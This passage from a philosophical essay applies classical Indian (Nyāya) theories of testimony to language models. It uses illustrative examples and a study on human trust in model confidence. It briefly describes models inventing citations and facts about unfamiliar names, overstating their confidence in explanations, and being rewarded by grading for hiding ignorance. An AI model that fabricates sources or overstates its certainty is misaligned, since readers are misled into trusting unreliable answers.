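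A language model is therefore not a trustworthy speaker on Vātsyāyana's definition, nor on the looser definitions of Vācaspati and Jayanta. Whether it can serve the same purpose as one depends on the subject, as Jayanta held that trustworthiness does for people. When a model states the boiling point of water, it draws on a good chain of sources, and no listener is hoping for a different number. It has no source for the clerk's birthday, and the usual way of grading models rewards it for hiding that.

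The question about the two medicines falls somewhere in between. There is plenty of reliable text about common drugs but less about rare combinations, and the patient wants to hear "yes". He can reduce the pressure towards that answer by asking without saying what he hopes. But a neutral question won't make up for missing information if the model has nothing reliable on his particular combination.

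## What makes a sentence fit to be believed

A patient who asks a model about his two medicines cannot see how developers trained it, but he can read its answer. Nyāya philosophers set conditions on the sentence as well as on the speaker. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gaṅgeśa's long chapter on testimony concentrates on grammar and meaning and does not discuss how a listener certifies a speaker.

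The conditions are syntactic expectancy (*ākāṅkṣā*), semantic fitness (*yogyatā*) and proximity (*āsatti*). Some lists add the speaker's intention, whose role Nyāya authors disputed.

### Expectancy and proximity

Expectancy is the need that one word has for another to complete its meaning. Someone who hears only "bring" asks "bring what?", and "the jar" completes the command. *The Nyaya Theory of Knowledge* (Chatterjee, 1939) gives "dog, horse, cow, man" as a string that lacks expectancy. Each word has a meaning, but none needs another, so the listener learns nothing about the animals.

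Gaṅgeśa considers a harder list. Sanskrit marks the object of an action with an ending on the noun, so "bring the cow" has separate parts for the cow, being the object, and bringing. Someone who recites "cow, being the object of an action, bringing" mentions all three. Gaṅgeśa allows that a listener could learn word meanings from this list, but not how the things are connected, because the list mentions the relation as another item without applying it to the cow. He therefore defines expectancy as incompleteness, meaning that the first word would not let the listener grasp the overall connection without the second.

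Proximity means that the words follow one another closely enough to be taken together. "Bring a cow" meets this condition when spoken in one breath. Chatterjee's counterexample is a person who spreads the same words over three days or three pages. The words then don't form a sentence, even though each still requires the others to complete the meaning and a cow can still be brought.

Language models seldom violate expectancy or proximity. An answer that stops at "The safe dose for a child of twenty kilos is" leaves expectancy unmet, and the reader notices at once. A failure of proximity in a looser sense is harder to notice. If an answer begins with "these medicines are safe together" and "unless you have kidney disease" appears three screens below, many readers will never connect the two.

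### What the listener must already know

To understand a sentence, a listener must first understand its words. In the Nyāya account, as Chatterjee describes it, the listener grasps the word meanings one after another, remembers the earlier ones, and combines them all on reaching the last word. This explains how people can understand a verse they have never heard before.

The Prābhākara branch of Mīmāṃsā disagreed. Its philosophers held that words have meaning only in connection with the action the sentence is about, so "cow" in "bring the cow" means a cow as something to bring. Chatterjee prefers this view, partly because children make assertions before they understand separate words.

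On the Nyāya account, the words supply meanings, and the sentence adds a relation between them. A patient who does not know the word "contraindicated" learns nothing from an answer that depends on it. Misunderstanding a word does more harm than not knowing it. Someone who thinks "inflammable" means "will not burn" can read a true warning and form a dangerous belief, although neither the writer nor the sentence was at fault.

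### Sprinkling with fire

A sentence is semantically fit if the things it mentions can stand in the relation it gives them. "He sprinkles it with water" is fit, while the standard example of an unfit sentence is "He sprinkles it with fire." The unfit sentence is still grammatical, because the verb can take an instrument and "with fire" supplies one.

Das draws on Mathurānātha, a commentator on Gaṅgeśa, to explain the failure. The ending on the Sanskrit word for fire marks fire as an instrument, and the verb specifies the action it is supposed to be an instrument of. But we know that no one can sprinkle with fire, so we know that this relation between fire and sprinkling does not hold.

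On a weak reading, fitness excludes only absurdities such as sprinkling with fire. A listener can detect these from general knowledge, without any information about the occasion. Because the weak test relies only on general knowledge, it does not exclude ordinary falsehoods. "He sprinkled the roses with water on Tuesday" passes even if it is false.

A sentence that is absurd when taken literally can still make sense. "The village is in the Gaṅgā" cannot be literally true, because the river is deep, so listeners take it to mean that the village is on the bank. Earlier authors held that listeners look for a second meaning because the sentence fails the test of fitness. Gaṅgeśa thought they do so because of a breakdown in how the words connect in their context, as when a host says "Usher in the sticks" and means the ascetics who carry them.

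### Gaṅgeśa's stronger condition

Gaṅgeśa defines fitness as the absence of knowledge that rebuts the sentence. In the fire example that knowledge is general, but the definition also covers knowledge of particular facts. Someone who looked into the well this morning and found it dry has knowledge that rebuts "There is water in the well". Nyāya authors applied the same idea to inference. An argument that fire is cold fails, however good it looks, because we already know that fire is hot.

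How much this condition excludes depends on whose knowledge counts. Nyāya authors believed in an omniscient God, Īśvara, and counted his knowledge as well as the listener's. A false report about the well is therefore unfit even for a traveller who doesn't know it is false. If only the listener's knowledge counted, the report would be fit for every traveller who had not yet heard the truth. Das makes this point while explaining an argument that Gaṅgeśa attributes to a Vaiśeṣika opponent, who needs to show that a liar's false sentence does not meet all three conditions.

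1. Suppose that "There is water in the well" is false, because the well is dry.
2. An omniscient being knows every fact, and therefore knows that the well is dry.
3. This knowledge rebuts the sentence.
4. A sentence is fit only if no knowledge rebuts it, so this one is unfit.

The same steps work for any false sentence, so every fit sentence is true. The proof that every true sentence is fit does not need God. If there is water in the well, nobody can know that there is none, because in Nyāya knowledge is always true. Nothing, then, rebuts a true sentence. Strong fitness and truth therefore apply to exactly the same sentences, provided that the words connect properly.

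God's awareness fits the Nyāya definition of knowledge a little awkwardly, because it is permanent and he never acquires it. But Das's wording of the definition, a true awareness that does not come from memory, can include it.

Without God, a sentence can be fit but false. Suppose the well dried up overnight and nobody has looked. The sentence is false, but it counts as fit because no one has the knowledge that would rebut it. One way to avoid this result is to count evidence that nobody has collected yet. Das at one point describes a defeater as evidence that would decisively show the content to be false, and anyone who looked into the well would find such evidence. This solution works less well for claims about the last thoughts of a man who died alone, because there may be no evidence of them left.

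The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy interprets Gaṅgeśa differently. It translates his condition as "there being no legitimate block to understanding a statement", and counts the listener's knowledge that the speaker is not trustworthy as such a block. On that interpretation, the same true sentence can be fit for one listener and unfit for another. On Das's interpretation, a listener's bad opinion of the speaker doesn't affect whether the sentence is fit, but it can stop the listener from recognising that it is fit.

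### How listeners misjudge fitness

The traveller who believes a liar about the well takes an unfit sentence to be fit. Gaṅgeśa's opponent uses this mistake to explain how a false sentence can produce a belief at all. On his account, the listener combines the words as if the sentence were fit.

Listeners also make the reverse mistake. Das gives the example of someone who has misleading evidence that an honest speaker is a liar. The speaker says something true that nothing rebuts, but the listener cannot reasonably judge that it is unrebutted, so he does not accept the sentence and gains no knowledge from it.

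Chatterjee reports that some later Nyāya authors required only that the listener notice nothing wrong with a sentence, not that he judge it fit. On their view, a listener who gives the matter no thought will believe what he hears unless he is aware of some incompatibility.

Jayanta's account also makes acceptance the normal result of understanding. Graheli finds no neutral stage in Jayanta at which a hearer understands a statement but has yet to accept it, although the common remark "I understand what you mean, but I don't accept it" suggests there is one. Jayanta treats false statements as improper uses of language. John Taber, a modern scholar whom Graheli discusses, is more cautious and thinks Nyāya does distinguish grasping what a statement means from grasping that it is true.

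Taber's distinction is hard to do without, because a person who recognises a lie usually knows exactly what the liar said. A Nyāya author might draw a reply from Gaṅgeśa's discussion: with utterances he does not count as testimony, the listener is aware only that "this being says this". But to know what the speaker says, the listener must already have put the words together.

Jayanta's account still plausibly describes the usual case. A thirsty traveller who hears about a well does not first consider the claim neutrally and then decide to believe it. If people believe whatever seems fit, anything that makes a sentence seem fit can make them believe it.

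### An invented citation

Suppose a student asks a language model whether afternoon naps help older people remember names. The model answers that Halvorsen and Pike tested 112 volunteers in 2014, found that those who napped recalled more names, and published the result in a certain journal. The journal and both researchers are real, but the researchers never wrote such an article.

The answer meets the conditions of expectancy and proximity. It also passes the weak test of fitness, since researchers do test volunteers, naps could affect memory, and journals publish such results. But it fails Gaṅgeśa's test, because Halvorsen knows that she never ran the study, and her knowledge rebuts the sentence.

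The student does not have Halvorsen's knowledge. She knows of nothing that rules the citation out, but the same would be true if the article existed. To apply the strong test, she would have to find out whether *anyone* has rebutting knowledge. She could check the journal's contents for 2014, but then she would be relying on the contents page instead of the model's word. Even a successful check would show only whether the article exists. Naps may well help older people remember names, although these two researchers never showed it.

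Fluent answers nearly always pass the weak test, because training makes a model's output resemble text that people have written, and people rarely write about sprinkling with fire. Coherence is therefore weaker evidence of knowledge in a model's answer than in a person's. People who bluff often misuse a technical term or describe an impossible procedure, so a coherent answer from a person is some evidence that the person knows the subject.

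Some made-up numbers show the difference. Suppose that 80 per cent of a speaker's answers are true, so the odds that a given answer is true are 4 to 1. If 95 per cent of his true answers and 50 per cent of his false ones are coherent, a coherent answer has odds of

4 × 0.95/0.50 = 7.6 to 1,

or a probability of about 88 per cent. Now suppose that a model is also right 80 per cent of the time, but that 99 per cent of its true answers and 98 per cent of its false ones are coherent. The odds become 4 × 0.99/0.98, or about 4.04 to 1, and the probability stays at roughly 80 per cent. A reader who is used to human bluffers will give the model credit for a test that almost everything it produces would pass.

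Detail can mislead in the same way. A detailed citation cannot be more probable than the bare claim that Halvorsen and Pike studied naps, because each added detail, such as the year or the number of volunteers, is one more thing that could be wrong. The detailed citation may still look better supported to the student.

### How the form of an answer changes belief

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how well people can tell a model's right answers from its wrong ones. In the study, 301 native English speakers in the United States each saw 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that each answer was correct.

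GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 answered multiple-choice questions on subjects from school physics to professional topics, and a version of GPT-4o gave short answers to trivia questions. The researchers chose questions across the whole range of model confidence, so GPT-3.5 was right on only 55 per cent of them, PaLM2 on 50 per cent and GPT-4o on 63 per cent.

For multiple-choice questions, the researchers measured the model's own confidence by the probability it gave to the chosen option. For trivia, they asked the model whether its proposed answer was true and used the probability it gave to "true". Participants never saw these numbers.

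In the first experiment, 122 participants read the models' default explanations. Steyvers and colleagues calculated how often a randomly chosen right answer had received a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect discrimination 1.

| Model | Model's own confidence | Participants' confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM2 | 0.746 | 0.602 |
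| GPT-4o | 0.781 | 0.592 |

The models' internal probabilities contained a good deal of information about which answers were right, but readers received very little of it. Readers who rated their knowledge of a subject highly were not detectably better than the others at judging which answers were right.

The researchers also compared the level of confidence with actual accuracy. They sorted the ratings into bands and calculated

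Σ (nₘ / N) × |confidenceₘ − accuracyₘ|,

where nₘ is the number of ratings in a band and N is the total. If people give a band of answers 85 per cent on average and 55 per cent of those answers are right, the difference for that band is 30 points. This error was much larger for participants than for the models. On the multiple-choice questions, it came mainly from participants trusting the answers too much.

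Some of that overconfidence may come from the choice of questions. The researchers deliberately included many that the models were unsure about, so participants who expected a model's usual performance would have overestimated its accuracy. But this does not explain why participants were so poor at telling right answers from wrong ones.

A second experiment, with 179 participants, varied the confidence stated in the models' answers ("not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure") and the length of the explanation (long, short or none). For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34, while an answer with only a statement of confidence had about nine.

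Longer explanations made participants more confident. The data were 25 times more probable if long and short explanations affected confidence differently than if they did not, and the evidence that short explanations raised confidence above no explanation was even stronger. But the extra length did not help participants spot errors. On the same scale from 0.5 to 1, they scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, a difference too small to count as evidence that length mattered. Both scores were bound to be low because the researchers had assigned the expressions of confidence without regard to the model's actual confidence.

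Steyvers and colleagues suggest two reasons why models' explanations sound more confident than their probabilities warrant. One is that human raters prefer long, detailed explanations. The other is that a model writes its explanation after its answer. Once the model has written "The answer is B", the most probable continuation is an argument for B, even if B was only slightly more probable than C.

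Wording had a strong effect too. Participants trusted "I am not sure" less than "I am somewhat sure", and trusted that less than "I am sure". This agrees with Mathurānātha's view that a listener gains knowledge from a sentence only if he doesn't doubt its fitness. An honest "I am not sure" raises that doubt in a reader who would otherwise have believed the answer by default.

To estimate the effect of honest wording, the researchers reanalyzed the second experiment using only the ratings where the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. In this subset, participants' confidence was closer to the models' real accuracy, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Because this result comes from selecting existing data, it needs a direct test with a system that words its answers this way. The models date from 2022 to 2024, and the gaps may be larger or smaller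 with current ones. The study also does not show whether the findings hold for long answers to open questions, where a model may be sure of one sentence and unsure of the next.

Wording that matched the model's confidence did not make participants' own answers more accurate, because they did not know enough about the subjects to replace a doubtful answer with a correct one. In the multiple-choice experiments they also had to choose an answer themselves, and 82 per cent of the time they chose the model's. When they chose a different one, they were right 33 per cent of the time, while the model had been right on 39 per cent of those questions.

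## True sentences from speakers who do not understand them

Gaṅgeśa's strong condition of semantic fitness concerns the sentence and whether anyone has knowledge that rebuts it. A sentence can therefore be fit even if its speaker does not know that it is true, or has no thoughts at all. Nyāya authors argued about such sentences using two stock characters, a parrot and a liar who tells the truth by mistake because he has his facts wrong.

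### The parrot and the mistaken deceiver

In the first case, as Das tells it, a parrot that can string words together at random is hidden behind a door. It imitates the voice of the listener's friend and says, "There is a pot in the next room." The listener thinks her friend is speaking, has no reason to distrust her, and believes the sentence, which is true.

In the other case, a man who thinks there is no pot in the next room lies to a listener by telling her there is one. She believes him. But there is a pot in the room, so what he told her is true.

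Early Nyāya authors have to deny that either listener gains knowledge. Neither speaker is trustworthy even on Vācaspati's relaxed definition, since the parrot has determined nothing and has no wish to convey anything, and the deceiver believes the opposite of what he says and hopes to mislead. As Das describes the early view, testimony transmits knowledge from speaker to hearer, and neither speaker has any to transmit.

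Yet Nyāya defines knowledge as true, newly acquired awareness, which points to the opposite verdict. In Gaṅgeśa's more exact version, the awareness must attribute a feature to something that has that feature, as when someone sees a yellow banana as yellow. The listener attributes a pot to the next room, and the next room contains one. Her awareness is also new, since she is not remembering the pot, and the definition does not exclude awareness that is true by luck.

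The difficulty comes from holding three claims together:

1. Every true, newly acquired awareness is an episode of knowledge.
2. Every episode of knowledge has causes that could not have produced an error.
3. The listener's awareness of the pot is true and newly acquired, but its causes could have produced an error, since the parrot might just as well have said "goat".

At least one of these claims must be false. Western philosophers met similar cases after Edmund Gettier's 1963 paper on why a justified true belief may fall short of knowledge, and many of them looked for a further condition that would exclude lucky beliefs. Gaṅgeśa instead kept the definition and changed the account of which causes matter, so that he could deny the third claim.

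### Is freedom from fault enough?

The two cases come up in Gaṅgeśa's *Jewel* during an argument about the Veda. His Mīmāṃsā opponent claims that the Veda has no author, since nobody remembers one, and so its authority must come from the absence of faults. The opponent adds that an ordinary sentence also gives knowledge simply because it has no faults.

Gaṅgeśa replies that a sentence can give knowledge even when it comes from a fault in the speaker. The mistaken deceiver wants to deceive, which is one of the four faults, but Gaṅgeśa treats his sentence as a source of knowledge because it agrees with the facts. Gaṅgeśa says the same of a slip of the tongue that happens to be true, as in Śrīharṣa's jar case.

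He also argues that a sentence can lack the usual faults and still give no knowledge. His examples are a sincere Buddhist who says that one should worship a stūpa (a Buddhist shrine) and a parrot that happens to utter something false. The Buddhist is a weak example, because a Mīmāṃsā philosopher could say that he is mistaken, and error is one of the usual faults. The parrot is harder to dismiss, since it has no beliefs that could be wrong and no wish to deceive.

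The opponent then uses the same cases against Nyāya. Nyāya authors require a merit among the causes of knowledge, and for testimony that merit was the speaker's true awareness of the sentence's content. The opponent asks where the merit is if the listener behind the door has knowledge.

Nyāya philosophers might answer that because no merit produced the parrot's sentence, it is not a source of knowledge. The opponent replies that the pot is there, so the listener's awareness is true and counts as knowledge by Nyāya's own definition.

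Another defence is to redefine fitness so that a sentence is fit only if nothing rebuts what the *speaker* has in mind. The deceiver believes there is no pot, and the pot's presence rebuts that, so his sentence would be unfit. The opponent objects that it is simpler to define fitness by what the sentence means, and that the deceiver's mistaken belief is about something else, the absence of a pot.

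The last defence is that people who hear a parrot learn only "this being says this" and form no belief about pots. But the listener has heard connected words and understood them, and the opponent thinks ordinary understanding requires nothing more. The hidden parrot case supports his view, because someone who hears the hidden parrot plainly does form a belief about the pot.

### God as the parrot's speaker

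Gaṅgeśa first gives a solution that he credits to "those who know the tradition". On this account, God (Īśvara) is an agent in bringing about every effect, including the parrot's utterance, and God knows that there is a pot in the next room. So the sentence does have a trustworthy speaker with a true awareness of its content, namely God rather than the parrot.

This seems to make God the speaker of every falsehood too, in which case no testimony would be false. The reply is that God has no false awareness, so when a parrot utters something false, nothing in God's knowledge corresponds to it and the utterance lacks the merit.

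The Vaiśeṣika school gives a similar reply. It holds that the listener infers from the words that the speaker is aware of a certain fact. The parrot is a counterexample, because the listener would wrongly infer that the speaker is aware of a pot. The school answers that in that case the sentence is comparable to the Veda, and God is the one who is aware.

Jayadeva, a fifteenth-century commentator on Gaṅgeśa, explains why a Nyāya author might appeal to God here. To make up his lie, a deceiver may have supposed for a moment that there was a pot, and his supposition was true. If such a lucky supposition could serve as the merit, testimony would include both sentences spoken from knowledge and sentences spoken from lucky guesses. The two kinds share no single property that would make them one source, so Nyāya would need to add a fifth source to its four. Tracing both kinds to God's knowledge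 avoids this.

According to Ghosh's *Tatparya and its role in verbal understanding*, later Nyāya authors attributed the intention behind a parrot's true sentences to God and the intention behind its false ones, such as "He sprinkles it with fire", to the bird's trainer. Ghosh objects that God is a cause of everything that happens, so his involvement cannot be the special cause of our understanding a particular sentence. A parrot repeats what it has picked up from people, and its words match the facts only by coincidence.

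Das also finds the appeal to God ad hoc, and it does seem to relabel the luck. We learn that God's knowledge was behind the sentence only by learning that the sentence is true.

### Fitness instead of the speaker's knowledge

Gaṅgeśa's own solution does not require the speaker to have knowledge. He writes that in ordinary life, the merit behind knowledge from words is either the sentence's semantic fitness, together with the other conditions on sentences, or the listener's correct awareness that these conditions hold. He argues that this account is simpler and that these conditions are necessary anyway, so the speaker's knowledge would be an extra requirement.

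The parrot's sentence about the pot is true, so nobody can have knowledge that rebuts it, which makes it fit. The listener correctly takes it to be fit. The same is true of the mistaken deceiver's sentence. The four faults deprive the listener of knowledge only when they make the sentence false. Das calls this view localism because it explains the listener's knowledge by facts about the sentence and the listener, not by anything earlier in the chain of causes.

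Gaṅgeśa considers a version of the objection that people usually say true things *because* they know them. He answers that the speaker's awareness of the content is causally superfluous (*anyathāsiddha*). In Das's illustration, a farmer tells a farmhand to bring the cow. She speaks because she wants him to act and is aware that these words will make him understand what to do. That awareness is about the words and their effect on him. Her earlier awareness of the content is not needed to produce the sentence, because the causes of the individual words are enough to produce the whole string, as they are in a parrot.

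This is a reasonable account of what it takes to produce a string of words, but it explains less well why a speaker is usually right. Suppose the listener's friend looks into the next room every morning and reports whether there is a pot. Her awareness of the words may set off each report, but what she saw determines which words she uses. If she stopped looking, her reports would match the room only by luck. A speaker can say one true thing without knowing it, but a long run of true sentences about a changing room needs some explanation, and her knowledge provides it. Gaṅgeśa can accept this, because he is explaining single episodes of knowledge, not track records.

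It is also doubtful that Gaṅgeśa has removed the luck. The listener behind the door is right to think that nothing rebuts the sentence, but only because there happens to be a pot. She would have accepted "There is a goat in the next room" just as readily. Gaṅgeśa can answer that a *correct* awareness of fitness never accompanies a false sentence, so the causes of her knowledge could not have produced an error. But since strong fitness coincides with truth, this means only that listeners who are right to take a sentence as true do not form a false belief from it. He therefore keeps the strict standard for sources of knowledge but makes it much easier to meet.

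The view also required Gaṅgeśa to give up a traditional proof of God's existence. Udayana and others had argued that the Veda gives knowledge, that knowledge from words needs a speaker who already knows, and that no human could independently know what the Veda teaches. If fitness is enough, the second premise is false. Gaṅgeśa draws this conclusion himself, although he believed in God and had other arguments for God's existence.

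### Right conclusions from wrong reasons

Reasoning can also reach a true conclusion by luck. Suppose a man mistakes mist on a hill for smoke and concludes that there is a fire, and there is one. Early Nyāya authors did not count this as a genuine inference, because the sign he relied on, smoke, was not there.

One could deny him knowledge by saying that he inferred a different, nonexistent fire, the one that would have gone with the smoke. Gaṅgeśa replies that the man could walk up the hill and recognise the fire he had inferred. Das finds this weak, since an opponent can deny that the man really recognises it. A second reply, which Gaṅgeśa takes from Śrīharṣa, is better. Someone who believes that all horned animals are cows sees horns in the distance and correctly concludes that the animal is a cow. In Nyāya, being a cow is a single property that all cows share, so there is no other cowhood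 that he could have inferred by mistake.

Gaṅgeśa applies his local solution only to testimony, and Jayadeva extends it to inference. He first shows that an inference can start from knowledge and end in error, or start from error and end in truth. A man correctly sees Pierre outside a café, goes in, and infers that Pierre is not inside, but Pierre has slipped in behind him. Another man mistakes a stranger outside for Pierre and draws the same conclusion, which is true because Pierre is somewhere else.

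For Jayadeva, the merit in an inference is therefore the correct awareness that the place has *something* that always comes with fire. The man who mistakes mist for smoke is still right about this, because any place with a fire has some such thing. As with fitness, the merit is present whenever the conclusion is true. Das reports that later Nyāya authors widely accepted this.

On this account, a student who gets a sum right because two errors cancel out would count as knowing the answer. Her teacher would still rightly mark the working wrong, because the same method will fail on the next sum.

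### The speaker's intention

Localism seems to conflict with Gaṅgeśa's further claim that testimony depends on the speaker's intention (*tātparya*), since a parrot has no such intention. He defines *tātparya* as the aim of an utterance, which is either an awareness the speaker wants the listener to have or an action the speaker wants her to take.

Listeners often need to know what the speaker intends to choose between meanings. Ghosh's example is *saindhava*, which can mean salt or a horse. "Bring the *saindhava*" is a request for salt at dinner and for a horse on the way to battle, and the listener infers from the setting which one the speaker wants. A teacher who says only "door" wants it opened if the lights have just failed and closed if a dust storm has blown up.

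Nyāya authors disagreed about this need. Chatterjee reports that some thought a listener must always know the intended meaning, while others required this only for ambiguous expressions. A third group did not count intention as a separate condition because they thought syntactic expectancy already covered it.

Das spells out a case from Mathurānātha in which the listener mistakes the speaker's intention. A believer tells an atheist friend "Hari exists", meaning the god Viṣṇu. But *hari* is also a word for a lion, and the atheist takes the sentence to mean that a lion exists. This is true, and he had no reason to doubt it. Does he gain knowledge from a sentence he has misunderstood?

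Gaṅgeśa accepts that the atheist gains knowledge about lions from his friend's sentence. He adds that the sentence is not a source of knowledge about Viṣṇu, whom the friend meant, because it has produced no knowledge of him. Most people would say that the atheist learned nothing *from his friend*, and Gaṅgeśa need not disagree, because on his view knowledge from words does not have to be knowledge from a person.

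Parrots raise a further problem for the view that a listener must grasp an intention to understand a sentence. People can understand a parrot's sentence even when they are certain that the bird means nothing by it. Appealing to God's intention seems not to help, because a parrot's chatter follows no rules of interpretation that would reveal it. The commentator Rucidatta reports two replies. Some say that the listener can grasp God's intention through the fitness of the sentence and the other conditions, which she has to grasp anyway. Others say that the requirement does not apply to parrots. The second reply is more plausible, since few people who hear a parrot think about what God intends.

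Philosophers of the Vedānta school used the parrot to attack the whole Nyāya account of intention. According to Chatterjee, they pointed out that a parrot may imitate phrases such as "who comes" and "who goes" without intending anything, and we understand the phrases easily. They concluded that *tātparya*, as a condition of knowledge from words, should mean the fitness of the words themselves to give a certain meaning. "The jar is in the room" is fit to convey a relation between a jar and a room, whoever or whatever utters it.

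Ambiguous words such as *saindhava*, which is fit to convey both salt and a horse, are a problem for this definition. Nandi's *Sahrdayāloka* reports that the *Vedānta-paribhāṣā*, a Vedānta manual, therefore adds that the speaker must not have uttered the words out of a wish to convey something else, so intention serves only to rule meanings out. Nandi compares the parrot to a recording, which also repeats someone's speech without any intention of its own. Nyāya authors answered that in such cases the intention is the original speaker's.

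The Vedānta argument shows that a sentence can be understood without an intention behind it, but not that listeners can do without *ascribing* one. The woman behind the door mistakenly thinks her friend means to tell her about a pot, and this may be part of why she believes the sentence so readily. People who know they are listening to a parrot may understand "There is a pot in the next room" without taking it as information about the room.

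### Does Gaṅgeśa really accept the parrot?

Das's interpretation is disputed. He argues against two modern scholars, P. K. Mukhopadhyay and Stephen Phillips, who hold that for Gaṅgeśa a listener gains no knowledge from either the parrot or the deceiver. According to Das, Mukhopadhyay reasons that in Nyāya only a speaker with the right merits can produce a sentence that is a source of knowledge, while Phillips reasons that Gaṅgeśa requires the listener to be aware of the speaker's intention, and the parrot has no intention.

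Das replies to Mukhopadhyay that Gaṅgeśa offers two solutions, one placing the merit in God's awareness and the other in the sentence or the listener, and that neither places it in the parrot. Against Phillips, Das cites Rucidatta's two replies and Gaṅgeśa's acceptance of the "Hari" case. Nandi is closer to Phillips on this point, and lists Gaṅgeśa among those who add knowledge of the intention as a fourth condition alongside expectancy, fitness and proximity.

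In his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on Gaṅgeśa, revised in 2024, Phillips says that for Gaṅgeśa a listener needs to grasp the intention only in some cases, such as when a sentence has several meanings. This weakens the argument that Das attributes to him. The entry also discusses a parrot, but there the listener knows that the sounds come from a parrot. This knowledge blocks her from putting them together as a sentence, so she gains no knowledge from them. The two verdicts are compatible because Das's parrot is hidden and his listener has no such block.

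Das has the better case on the hidden parrot. Gaṅgeśa uses the mistaken deceiver as a counterexample to Mīmāṃsā, and the counterexample works only if the deceiver's listener gains knowledge. His son Vardhamāna, also a Nyāya author, uses the same case to show that a fault in the speaker need not stop a sentence from being a source of knowledge. The main difficulty for Das is Gaṅgeśa's formal definition of testimony, which requires a true awareness of the content to produce the utterance. Das reconciles this definition with the parrot case by appealing to God's awareness, but that appeal belongs to the solution Gaṅgeśa went on to replace, so the definition is still hard to reconcile with his localism.

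### Language models as parrots

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues, described a language model as a system that stitches together pieces of language according to how they tend to combine, without reference to meaning. "Stochastic" means governed by chance. Their parrot resembles the parrot behind the door, which also strings words together at random and understands none of them.

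Later research has made this description hard to defend for newer models. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic looked inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a 2024 model, for patterns of activity that correspond to particular concepts. They then altered some of these patterns to see how the output changed.

When researchers asked a language model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a pattern for Texas became active inside the model before it answered "Austin". When they replaced that pattern with one for California, the answer changed to "Sacramento". So the model had derived an intermediate fact and used it, rather than simply matching "Dallas" and "capital" with a word that often appears near them.

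The researchers also found a modest kind of planning. The model was completing a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". A pattern for "rabbit" was active before the model wrote the second line, which ended with that word. When the researchers suppressed the pattern, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit".

In this model, a group of patterns that leads it to decline questions is active by default, and patterns for familiar names switch that group off. This can happen even when the model has little information about the person, and it then invents an answer that could be true only by luck. When the researchers deliberately activated the patterns for a familiar name in a question about Michael Batkin, a made-up name, the model claimed that he played chess.

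Lindsey and colleagues say the method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The results also do not show that the model is aware of Texas. In Nyāya an awareness belongs to a self, and a pattern of activity in a network may not be an awareness in this sense. But the results do show that some answers, unlike a parrot's sentence about the pot, depend on an internal representation of the subject.

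### One model, two dates

Applying localism to a language model again extends the theory. Suppose Meera and Tom each ask the same model when the public library in a small town opened. The correct year is 1908. The training text contained only a few conflicting hints, and the network gives 1908 a probability of 40 per cent and 1909 a probability of 35 per cent, with the rest divided among other years. The program picks a year at random, weighted by these probabilities. Meera gets "The library opened in 1908" and Tom gets "The library opened in 1909". Each believes the answer and knows of no evidence against it.

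On the localist view, Meera now knows when the library opened, because she correctly takes her sentence to be fit. Tom does not know, because the town's records contradict his sentence. An early Nyāya author would say that neither has gained knowledge, since nothing that produced the answers had determined the date.

Localism does not help Meera and Tom decide whether to believe the model. They asked the same question and saw the same confident wording, so Meera has no more reason to believe her answer than Tom has to believe his. On Gaṅgeśa's account, if a thousand people asked, about 400 would gain knowledge, but none of them could tell from the answer that they had.

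Meera could ask again in a new conversation. With these probabilities, the second answer will give a different year about 70 per cent of the time, which would show her that the network gives no year a high probability. If it had given the right year a probability of 98 per cent, the two answers would differ only about 4 per cent of the time. But if she sees both "1908" and "1909" before she has made up her mind, she will doubt both, and someone who doubts a sentence's fitness gains no knowledge from it. So, on the localist view, asking twice can keep a careful reader from knowing a date that a careless reader could learn from the first answer.

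This result is awkward but not contradictory. The careful reader has avoided a 60 per cent risk of error and given up a 40 per cent chance of a true belief. That reader is reading more sensibly, but Gaṅgeśa's theory is about which readers have knowledge, which is a separate matter.

### Right by chance and right by design

The parrot behind the door does not understand its sentence, and it would have said the same thing if the room had been empty. The first defect does not cause the second, since each can occur without the other. The mistaken deceiver understands his sentence and is still right only by chance. A speaking clock, which announces the time from recorded words, understands nothing, but a working clock is right by design, because it would announce a different time if the hour were different.

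| Source of a true sentence | Understands it? | Would the words have changed with the facts? | Knowledge on the early view? | Knowledge on the localist view? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friend who looked into the room | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mistaken deceiver | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Hidden parrot | No | No | No | Yes |
| Speaking clock | No | Yes | Only if its makers count as the speakers | Yes |
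| Model on the boiling point of water | Disputed | Yes, through the training text | Only if the chain of sources counts | Yes |
| Model on the small-town library | Disputed | Hardly | No | Yes, if the date is right |

A language model is much more like the clock than the parrot when it states the boiling point of water. If water boiled at 90 degrees at sea level, textbooks would give that figure and the network would have learned it. The same network produces the sentence about the library, but that answer is so weakly linked to the fact that the model is close to a parrot. Research on what goes on inside models can help tell such cases apart, but it cannot support a single verdict on everything a model produces.

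Localism misses this difference because it puts "Yes" in every row where the sentence is true. The early view captures the difference, but only by requiring a speaker who knows, so it has trouble accounting for the clock. The early authors wanted the speaker to provide a cause that ties the words to the facts, and a machine can contain such a cause without knowing anything.

Ghosh's remark about trainers suggests how an early Nyāya author might accommodate machines. Suppose the friend looks into the next room each morning and teaches the parrot to say what she saw. The parrot understands no more than before, but what it says now depends on what she saw in the room. An early Nyāya author could call the friend the speaker and the parrot her instrument. It is harder to say who plays the friend's role when a language model produces a sentence.

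## Whether anyone is speaking when a language model answers

The friend who trains the parrot knows what is in the next room and chooses the bird's words, but a language model may produce an answer without anyone having known it or chosen the words. Freschi raises the same problem with a clock that pronounces "It is 8 o'clock". Someone who believes the clock may be learning from words or only reading an instrument that makes speech sounds.

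### A clock that speaks

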